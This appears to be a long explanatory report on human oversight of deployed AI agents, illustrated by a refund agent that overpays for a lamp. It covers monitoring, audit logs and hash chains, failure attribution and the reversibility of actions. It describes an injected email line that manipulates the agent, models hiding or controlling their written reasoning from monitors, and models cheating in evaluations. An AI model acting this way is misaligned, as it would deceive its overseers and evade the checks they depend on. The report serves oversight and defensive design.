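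- Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.
- People who reach 750 sessions within months may have differed from other users at the start.

The averages also don't show whether the interruptions happened in the auto-approved sessions. They could have come mostly from sessions where users were still approving actions by hand.

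Some evidence favours a more charitable view of people's trust in automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, compared with 18.7% for the others, so a trusting attitude need not mean inattention. Intervening less is also reasonable when the system has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

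*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the habit reading, at least for errors that produce no warning. In its experiment, 36 programmers each worked on six Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants had been told that those checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

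Beginners in Python caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the exact percentages mean little with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that using agents a lot is enough to make someone good at monitoring them.

A visible failure seemed to make people check more carefully, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those eleven tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

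Experienced users probably do notice a run that stalls or throws errors. For plausible work with a hidden mistake, the evidence for skilled monitoring is much weaker, and companies that run agents could collect better data:

| Measurement | If users monitor skilfully | If users have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in auto-approved runs | Catch rate holds or rises with experience | Catch rate falls with experience |
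| Which runs users interrupt | Mostly runs that are going wrong | Runs that are slow or visibly broken, but few with hidden errors |
| When users interrupt | Before the damaging action | After the damage appears |
| The same users over several months | Checking moves to the riskiest actions | Checking declines everywhere |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar evidence wherever a firm says that a person approves an agent's actions. This includes how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch harmless planted errors. Approval time alone would be a poor measure. The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

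### What a clean record is worth

The shop's manager might stop checking refunds after 300 in a row without a known failure. If each refund independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* refunds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

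The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 300 clean refunds the bound is about 1%, a failure rate that would mean three wrong refunds a day at 300 refunds a day. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean refunds, or 100 days' worth.

For small losses, a bound of 1% may be enough. But suppose that once in 1,000 runs the agent emails other customers' details to a stranger, and that each leak costs the shop €50,000. The average cost is €50 per run, nearly the price of the lamp, yet there is a 74% chance (0.999<sup>300</sup>) that 300 runs would produce no leak.

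The calculation also assumes that the shop notices every failure. If staff notice only 39% of them, the share of silent defects that the programmers fixed, the bound rises from 1% to about 2.6%. The assumption that claims are independent is also doubtful, because 300 claims about the same lamp test the agent less than 300 varied ones, and a fraudster who finds wording that works will use it again.

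An agent's track record also reflects any human review of its work. If a worker had to approve each payment before the agent made it, a clean record of 300 payments reflects both the agent and the worker. Before removing the worker, the manager should count the wrong payments that the agent proposed and the worker refused.

A new task can invalidate the record in the same way. Three hundred lamp refunds are little evidence of how a model will handle sofa refunds, or exceptions if the record included none. After a model update, the old bound no longer applies even to lamps, because the new model may fail on cases the old one handled. Published test results go out of date just as quickly. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model running with Codex's automatic reviewer. By the time Anthropic published the result in August, OpenAI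 had released a new version of the reviewer, and Anthropic noted that this could change the figure.

The shop can rerun old cases on the new model before switching, but some differences will be noise. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that some outcomes changed when an unchanged agent ran the same airline tasks twice. The shop would therefore also need to run the old model twice to see how much its results vary without an update. Even a successful rerun covers only the old cases.

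Lee and See's grounds for trust include past performance and process (how the system works and whether that suits the situation). The shop's €100 cap limits each payment from the first run, and still does after a model update if the payment tool stays the same. For rare, expensive failures, a limit that someone understands and has tested can justify more trust than months of runs without a failure.

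### Explanations, confidence scores and undo buttons

Designers often try to improve how people rely on an agent by showing them more of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with a web-browsing agent. In their first study, 12 people used an interface that listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

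The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, also with 12 people, participants found errors faster with it. Their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, though the study was too small to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, so their confidence in those cases was less well calibrated. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

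*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) found a similar pattern with explanations of single predictions. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but didn't make them more accurate than they had been after seeing only the prediction.

Explanations can help people decide when to rely on an AI if they point to something a person can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. Earlier work reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) suggests that confidence scores help people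 match their trust to a model's performance but don't by themselves improve the decisions people and models make together.

This is a reason for the shop to show the order's €60 price next to the proposed €100 payment, rather than add a paragraph about the agent's reasoning or a "92% confident" label.

An undo button can reduce the harm from a mistake, but only if someone notices the mistake in time to use it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which tested whether agents' actions could be restored, calls the existence of an undo command "an insufficient justification for autonomy", partly because some effects outside the system can't be reversed. It didn't test how people behave when they have an undo button. They might check payments less because they expect to be able to cancel them later. The shop could test this by giving half its workers a cancel button and comparing how many planted errors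 each group catches before the money leaves.

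## Auditability: establishing afterwards what happened and who decided it

Suppose a support worker notices on Monday that the refund agent paid back €100 for the €60 lamp on Friday. It is too late to cancel the payment, but the manager still needs to know how it happened, whether it broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that in most deployed agent systems nobody can answer these questions with confidence.

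They define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system kept to the rules and to assign responsibility if it didn't. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing the run from that evidence. A company could build an auditable pipeline and never audit it, and auditing a pipeline that leaves too little trustworthy evidence would reveal very little.

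Monitoring takes place while someone can still intervene. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting mistakes and unauthorised actions so that a safeguard or a person can respond. A monitor might stop a bad payment without keeping any record of it. The vocabulary isn't settled. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses "audit" for examining a model before deployment and "investigation" for the work after an incident.

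An explanation of why the system did something is not always evidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that people can test from stories that merely rationalise an outcome. "The amount came from the customer's email" is easy to test if the shop kept the email, while "The claim seemed genuine" is hard to test.

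### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions from the verdict an auditor should be able to give. The verdict covers what the action was, in what context it happened, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. Each part requires a different kind of evidence.

The table applies the main metric for each dimension to an invented log of the lamp case. The agent looked up the order, a worker approved a refund, and the agent then paid, emailed the customer and closed the ticket. The log records all of these steps except the approval. The shop has four rules: pay only to the original card, never pay more than €100, never refund an item twice, and get a worker's approval before paying more than €50.

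| Dimension | Main metric | Result for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | 4 of 5 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record covers | 4 of 5, with the approval phase missing |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle | 3 of 4 |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility back to whoever started the run | 3 of 5, because the payment's chain lacks the approver |
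| Evidence integrity | A level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digitally signed) | 0, because staff can edit the log unnoticed |

Most of these metrics should be paired with a second one. The first metric, for example, counts a log entry in full even if it shows only that the agent called the payment tool, and not the amount. Nian and colleagues therefore also measure record fidelity, the average share of the necessary fields that are present in each recorded action. If a payment entry should contain an amount, an order, a card and a time, and the card is missing, its fidelity is 75%.

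Lifecycle coverage matters because a successful action can look innocent without its history. The agent might first have requested €150, exceeded the cap, and then requested €100. A log that contains only the second request would hide an attempt to find the highest amount the tool would pay.

The framework also measures the delay between a violation and the point when the record is sufficient to establish it. This doesn't include the time until someone checks the record, which can be much longer, as the 72 days before Anthropic discovered the false police tip suggest.

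A run counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on each main metric. Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to whoever deploys the system and offer no guidance on choosing them. This is a weakness because the metrics weigh every action equally. A shop that required 80% of actions to appear in the record would accept the lamp log's score on that metric, even though the action missing from the log is the one a person decided.

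### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

The framework allows three results when an auditor checks a rule against a record: comply, violate, and undecidable (⊥). The result is undecidable if any field needed to check the rule is missing from every relevant entry, because no combination of those entries can supply the missing field.

Suppose the shop made 300 refunds on Friday, 120 of them for more than €50, and its log records payments but not approvals. To check the approval rule for those 120, an auditor needs the amount, the time of payment, the approver and the time of approval. The last two are missing. The auditor can't tell whether the workers approved the payments, because the log would look the same either way. Recording every search and email in more detail would make the log longer but still wouldn't show whether the workers approved them.

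Once the shop records approvals, a missing approval indicates a problem. If the log contains approvals for 118 of the 120 payments, either the other two went through without approval or the log failed to record their approval, and someone can investigate those two cases.

The proposition is slightly too strong as stated. The amounts of the 180 smaller refunds are enough to show that they complied with the approval rule, because refunds of that size needed no approval. A payment of €150 breaks a rule that requires both an approval and a maximum of €100, whether or not anyone approved it. It is more accurate to ask which fields each case needs. The engineer should still write down the rules first and design the log around them, because a field added later will not record what happened last Friday.

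### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of evidence, all from tools that members of their own group developed.

They first scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 44% of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from a model. They treat this as indirect evidence of poor auditability, reasoning that code without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The inference is plausible but loose. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices.

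The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and less than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of them. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the calculation used earlier for clean refunds, blocking 48 out of 48 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, even for attacks of the same kind.

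Aegis records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, so the audit is incomplete even though recording adds little overhead. The 8.3-millisecond figure excludes the time people spend reading the records.

The remaining experiments simulate the loss of the log. Implicit execution tracing uses a secret key to slightly alter the statistics of each agent's wording, so that someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, a measure of attribution by agent was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. For the shop, this method might show which agent drafted an email, but it could not show whether a worker approved the payment, because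 the approval leaves no trace in the wording.

Nobody has yet put these pieces together in an audit of one deployed system, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on its own content and on the fingerprint before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(e<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

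Here e<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry *i*, h<sub>i</sub> is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. A toy version that can be checked by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the amount in euros and keeps the last three digits, starting from a fingerprint of 0.

In Friday's log, the order price was €60, the worker approved €60 and the agent paid €100. To hide the mismatch, someone at the shop changes the recorded approval to €100.

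| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Altered amount | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order price | €60 | 60 | €60 | 60 |
| 2. Worker's approval | €60 | 920 | €100 | 960 |
| 3. Payment | €100 | 620 | €100 | 860 |

If the culprit changes only the amount, an auditor who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 960, but the log contains 920. If the culprit also replaces 920 with 960, the third fingerprint should be 860, but the log still contains 620. To hide any change, the culprit must therefore recompute every fingerprint after it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same fingerprint. The toy function lacks this protection, since changing the amount to €1,060 would leave the fingerprint the same.

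A culprit who can write to the whole log can recompute the rest of the chain. The altered log, now ending in 860, is still consistent, so the auditor can detect the change only by knowing from another source that Friday's log ended in 620. The shop could send the last fingerprint to its accountant every night, or have an outside service sign it. A signature from the shop's own server adds little if the culprit can also use the server's key. Deleting the newest entries is even easier to hide because the shorter chain remains valid, but an outside copy of the last fingerprint exposes that too.

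The outside copy can reveal only changes made after it was sent. If the accountant receives the fingerprint at midnight, someone could have changed the log at six the evening before without leaving a sign. Nian and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, signing an old log today cannot show whether it was changed before the signature.

A hash chain protects log entries whether or not they are true. If an agent writes its own log, it can record an approval that never happened, and the chain will preserve that entry. The gate or the payment tool should therefore write the log, and the agent's credentials shouldn't give it write access. The bank's statement is a useful second record of the payment because the shop can't edit it.

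### What code, models and people leave behind

An auditor can usually find out why code chose a step by running it again. The shop's 30-day rule always gives the same answer for the same two dates. To repeat the decision, the auditor needs the version of the rule in force on Friday and the order record as it stood then. If the courier has since corrected the delivery date, today's record could lead to a different result. The version can also differ between servers, as it did at Knight Capital, where one of eight servers was running different code from the others.

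Rerunning a model is less conclusive. Models usually select their words partly at random, the provider may have replaced the model since the original run, and a search may now return different results. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* found that even an unchanged agent can reach different outcomes on the same task. An auditor therefore needs a record of the original run's inputs, outputs and model version.

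New runs can still help to identify a cause. If the email contained the false line about a supervisor clearing €100, the auditor could run the case 100 times with the line and 100 times without it. If the agent pays €100 in 90 runs with the line and in three without it, the line very probably made the difference on Friday. This experiment applies the test for effective control and provides the kind of testable explanation that Al-Refai and colleagues ask for.

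Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought, but this text may not reliably show why they acted. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organisations, describes it as a useful way to detect an intent to misbehave but warns that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which models often gave answers inconsistent with their written reasoning. The two matched better when the model was smaller or the task harder, perhaps because the model then needed to write out its steps to solve the problem.

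Deciding a €60 refund is easy for a current model, so the shop's model can probably do it without writing out any reasoning. The reasons it does write may therefore have little to do with the decision.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming less useful to investigators. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, new models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to. It also concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

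OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. It also reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase the model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

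An auditor should still keep the model's written reasoning. If the model wrote that a supervisor had already cleared €100, the auditor knows which line of the email to test. That line may still have influenced the model even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Asking the model on Monday why it paid gives even weaker evidence, because it remembers nothing of Friday beyond the log someone gives it and will produce a plausible account of whatever the log contains.

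The record of a person's approval often contains a name, a time and the word "approved", which shows who clicked but not what was on the screen. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the researchers deliberately displayed a dangerous command in place of the one that would run. A log containing only the real command and the click would have misrepresented what those testers had agreed to. The same could happen by accident at the shop if the approval screen showed the €60 order price and cut off the proposed €100.

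The shop should therefore save the exact text and figures the worker saw, the version of the approval screen, and how long the request was open. Workers can explain their decisions in a way that code can't, but few who handle 300 refunds a day will remember Friday's refund for the lamp. The shop should also record a timeout as a timeout. If the supervisor was asleep when the ten minutes ran out, an entry with the supervisor's name and "approved" attributes the decision to someone who never made it.

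For all three kinds of decision-maker, it helps to write a log entry before the action as well as after it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a design that records each action beforehand, afterwards and on error, with a link to the request that triggered it. If the payment tool crashes after the bank has accepted a payment but before the confirmation arrives, a log that records only successes will have no record of that payment.

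### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even a complete log may not make the cause obvious. Researchers call the task of finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a precise form. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let *τ* be the actual run, and let *τ*<sup>(i,t)</sup> be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

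Z(*τ*) = 1 and Z(*τ*<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. In Friday's run, the model first accepted the false clearance, then skipped the eligibility check, then requested €100. Correcting any of these would have prevented the bad payment, so accepting the false clearance counts as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts label the agent and step responsible for each. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. They then tested language models on the same task in three ways: processing the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. On the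 long logs of Magentic-One, the best method found the right step only 8.77% of the time.

Later results are better but still modest. In October 2026, *DeFA* (2026) reported scores for the step-by-step method on the same failures, as a baseline for a newer method. The step-by-step method named the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. In about 60%, its answer was within three steps of the right one. An investigator facing a log of 90 messages could therefore start with the seven centred on the method's answer, though the mistake would lie elsewhere in about four cases out of ten.

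Progress is hard to measure because the labels are hard to obtain. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids relying on human judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that failed as a result, so the cause of each failure is known. But inserted errors can differ from natural ones in ways that make them recognisable, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such cues in Who&When Pro. It also found that, on another collection containing both kinds of error, a simple classifier reading one turn at a time tied overall with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, only because it did better on the inserted errors. The classifier did worse on the natural errors, which are the kind that occur in practice.

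Identifying the step where an error occurred also doesn't establish who was responsible for it. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent reads an outdated instruction file, which lists the ordinary payment route for invoices under $50,000, although the current policy has lowered that limit to $25,000. The agent wrongly sends a $45,000 invoice through the ordinary route, ignoring a field that requires review by the procurement department. An attribution tool might select the routing step, but it is more useful to find that somebody changed the policy and nobody updated the file. An investigator can establish that only if the log includes the version of the instructions the agent received.

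For now, these tools are good enough to suggest where a person should look first, but their error rates are too high for an organization to use them to decide whom to discipline.

### Disclosure, privacy and the volume of records

A shop that buys its agent from a vendor depends on the vendor's records and on what the vendor discloses about them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiled information on 30 prominent agents from public sources and correspondence with their developers, and found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. Nian and colleagues propose a short "Auditability Card" for such disclosures, with one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. In their sample card for Aegis, they answer the sixth question by stating that Aegis has no built-in recovery.

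Recording everything can expose private information. The customer with the 34-day-old lamp told the shop about two weeks in hospital, and a full log would keep that medical information, possibly for years, where many employees could read it. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting and storing fingerprints instead of content, but say they haven't established which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit.

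Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, which seems to make the conflict worse. The shop can avoid this by keeping the email in a separate store and putting only a fingerprint of it in the chain. If the customer asks for deletion, the shop can then delete the email without breaking the chain. The fingerprint should also cover a random number that the shop deletes with the email. Otherwise someone could work out short contents, such as an amount, by hashing every possibility until one matched.

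The deletion still leaves a gap in the record, because an auditor can later confirm that an email existed but not that it justified an exception. The shop could keep a less sensitive field, such as "medical exception, evidence seen by worker 12", though the auditor would then have to rely on worker 12's account.

Full logs can also overwhelm the people who review them. If each of the 300 daily refunds produces 20 entries, the shop adds 6,000 entries a day. Software can check all of them against rules such as the cap and the approval requirement, so that people review only the violations and the cases the software can't decide. Software can't reliably apply a rule about exceptional circumstances, because that takes judgement. These checks also can't find a problem that no rule covers, such as the smoking lamp.

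A random sample helps with both. If a worker reviews 20 refunds a day and a certain kind of mistake affects one refund in 100, the sample has an 18% chance of including one on a given day and about a 75% chance over a week. The worker then has to recognise it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, UK AISI says that the reviewers who check its results by hand before publication have so far caught every model that cheated, but warns that such review may not keep up with more capable models. The institute can't count cheating that its reviewers missed. The shop could estimate how many mistakes its worker misses by planting a few faulty runs in the weekly sample, as it does with approvals.

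## Reversibility: which actions can be taken back

An audit can establish why the shop paid €100 for a €60 lamp, but it doesn't return the extra €40. Whether the shop can take an action back depends on what the action changed and who now controls the result. *Can You Undo It?* sets three requirements for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
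- The actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Closing a ticket usually meets all the requirements. The ticket system keeps the old status, the agent can reopen the ticket, and the customer can't see whether it is open. The €100 payment meets only the requirement for a record. The shop can't take the money out of the customer's account, and the customer may have spent it.

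The shop can still seek compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. If the customer sends back €40, the shop's balance is right again, but the customer has spent part of an evening on the shop's mistake. *Can You Undo It?* counts an action as compensable only if making up for it has a limited and knowable cost, so having a refund button isn't enough to make an action compensable.

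An action's reversibility is separate from its severity, which is how much harm it does. Sending a thank-you email with a typo can't be undone, but it does little harm. Knight Capital could sell the shares its router had bought by mistake, but it still lost more than $460 million.

### Five classes, four classes and a score

*Can You Undo It?* sorts tool calls into five classes:

- R0: the call changes nothing.
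- R1: the actor can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost.
- R3: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access rights belong here.
- R4: nobody can recall the effect or make up for it. Any intended disclosure to outsiders belongs here, even if the sender can delete the message.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working on it. They classify actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. They use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, which is confusing because the word normally describes an action that is safe to repeat. Closing a ticket is idempotent in the normal sense, since closing it twice has the same effect as closing it once, but it does change the ticket.

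They argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, a better model or planner cannot avoid the cost of making up for it. This follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, the shop can reduce the cost only by changing its tools or postponing the costly steps, for example by holding every payment for an hour before sending it.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score between 0 and 1. A person first records how each tool's effect can be undone. Before an agent's call runs, software searches these records for a recovery path and scores each step *u* in it. An exact inverse gets the weight *w* that the person assigned to it, which reflects their confidence in the record. Compensation gets *w*(1 − loss), and an effect outside the system gets 0. The score of the whole path π is that of its weakest step:

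φ(π) = min φ(*u*), for all steps *u* in π

The gate blocks any call that scores below 0.80. Suppose the shop's engineer records that cancelling a pending refund compensates for it, with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 for the bank's fee. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, so the refund goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and the gate would block the refund.

The three schemes give roughly these results for the refund pipeline:

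| Step | *Can You Undo It?* | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | R0 | Idempotent | No score needed |
| Look up the order | R0 | Idempotent | No score needed |
| Decide eligibility | R0 | Idempotent | No score needed |
| Pay, while the shop can still cancel | R2 | Compensable | Above 0, depending on the fee |
| Pay, once the money has arrived | R3 | Irreversible | 0 |
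| Email the customer | R4 | Compensable | 0 |
| Close the ticket | R1 | Reversible | Close to 1 |

The two classifications rank a sent email and a completed payment in opposite orders. Zhai and colleagues treat the email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate a computer through its screen, likewise classifies mistaken notifications as compensable and settled payments as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* ranks the email as worse because nobody can make the customer forget it, while the customer can return the money.

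The right order depends on the email. A correction is enough when the email gives the wrong refund amount, but not when it contains another customer's address, so a scheme that puts every email in the same class will misclassify one of these two.

Gating actions by this score can also block legitimate ones. Kang and colleagues tested their gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company, and fell for five of the six models in retail. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges that customers can legitimately request, because these had effects outside the system. In the lamp shop, it could block the refunds that the pipeline was built to pay.

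Even the gains may have little to do with the scoring. In one airline test, a version of the gate that refused nearly every change improved the task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Reversibility affects how much harm a mistake does, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular call is a mistake.

### How arguments and deployment change the class

A tool call's arguments are the details the model fills in, such as an amount or a file name. They can affect whether the call is reversible more than the choice of tool does. For example, a database tool that accepts any command can look up an order or delete every order. *Can You Undo It?* therefore classifies a tool by its worst possible effect, and lowers the class only for narrowly defined uses.

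Such exceptions are easy to get wrong. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. An AI assistant that helped rate the tools put a browser's search tool in R0 because it missed an option to save results to a file.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the deployment. Overwriting the shop's refund policy is irreversible if no other copy exists, but restorable if the shop saves a copy first. *Can You Undo It?* allows the lower class only if the software confirms the copy before the call runs. If the copying fails, the call goes back to its original class. The copy covers only that file, so it can't justify a lower class for an email sent in the same run.

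An action's class can also change during a run. A payment moves from R2 to R3 when the money arrives. An email to a supplier becomes more dangerous once the agent has read customers' medical details. Once the agent has read data, the software released with *Can You Undo It?* treats any call that can send data out as R4, unless the deployer has approved every destination.

### The registry and what recovery tests found

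*Can You Undo It?* classifies 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to software. Of these tools, 333 change nothing, 31 are restorable, 18 are compensable, 39 are hard to recover from and 115 are irreversible. Among the 203 that change something, 57% are irreversible and 15% can be restored exactly.

These labels are drafts written with AI assistance. One of the two authors reviewed 150 tools, mostly approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools rated, 75 received the same class as in the registry, 67 a higher one and six a lower one.

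Most of the disagreement was in the middle classes, R1 to R3, where only 17 of 80 ratings matched, compared with 58 of 68 in R0 and R4. The reviewer agreed with the registry on just one of the 31 tools it calls restorable. The review deliberately included many tools from the middle classes, so the overall match would be higher, about 74%, if the same rates held across the whole registry. But designers would most want reliable labels at the boundary between restorable and compensable, since it can determine whether an agent may act alone. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it.

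Tool makers can already attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it reaches outside systems. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's official blog, software should assume the worst about a tool without hints and shouldn't rely on hints from an untrusted server. None of the four hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action. When the researchers converted the hints into classes for 481 tools, 118 classes differed from those in the registry, partly because no combination of hints corresponds to "compensable".

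The researchers also tested recovery directly. In the file tests, an agent changed a text file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to remove the agent's change in three ways:

| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot of the whole file | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
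| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge, using the saved copy | Removed only the agent's change | Left the file alone |

A snapshot contains everything as it was at one moment, so restoring it also removes whatever people have added since. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly changes "30 days" to "20 days" in the refund policy at 9:00, and the manager adds a section on sofas at 11:00. A worker who restores the 8:59 version at noon corrects the refund period but also deletes the sofa section.

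A database test shows how undoing an action can appear to succeed while destroying later work. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the other person's row was gone. A recovery test should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

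Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, had similar problems. Its documented undo command worked for an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). But when a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two versions, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress.

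The researchers also closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a richer editor was lost in all three. Closing a tab therefore can't be put in one reversibility class for every browser and editor.

The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They also made every change one after another, so the tests didn't cover problems that two people writing at the same moment could cause.

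### A share of tools is not a share of actions

The registry classes 21% of its tools as irreversible, whereas Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. The first figure is a share of available tools and the second is a share of calls, so the two are compatible.

The shop's agent has four tools, for searching orders, paying refunds, sending emails and closing tickets. Only the email tool is in R4, so 25% of the tools are in R4. A difficult case might need 17 searches, one payment, one email and one closure, so 5% of the calls would be in R4. If the engineer added six search tools that the agent never used, R4's share of the tools would fall to 10%, but the agent would behave as before.

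Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference in one of their results. They define a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They conclude that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with an unavoidable cost. The shop's ratio is 0.5, which would mean at least ten such actions in the 20-call case, but there are only two. The formula would hold if the agent used every tool equally often, but agents usually search and read much more than they pay.

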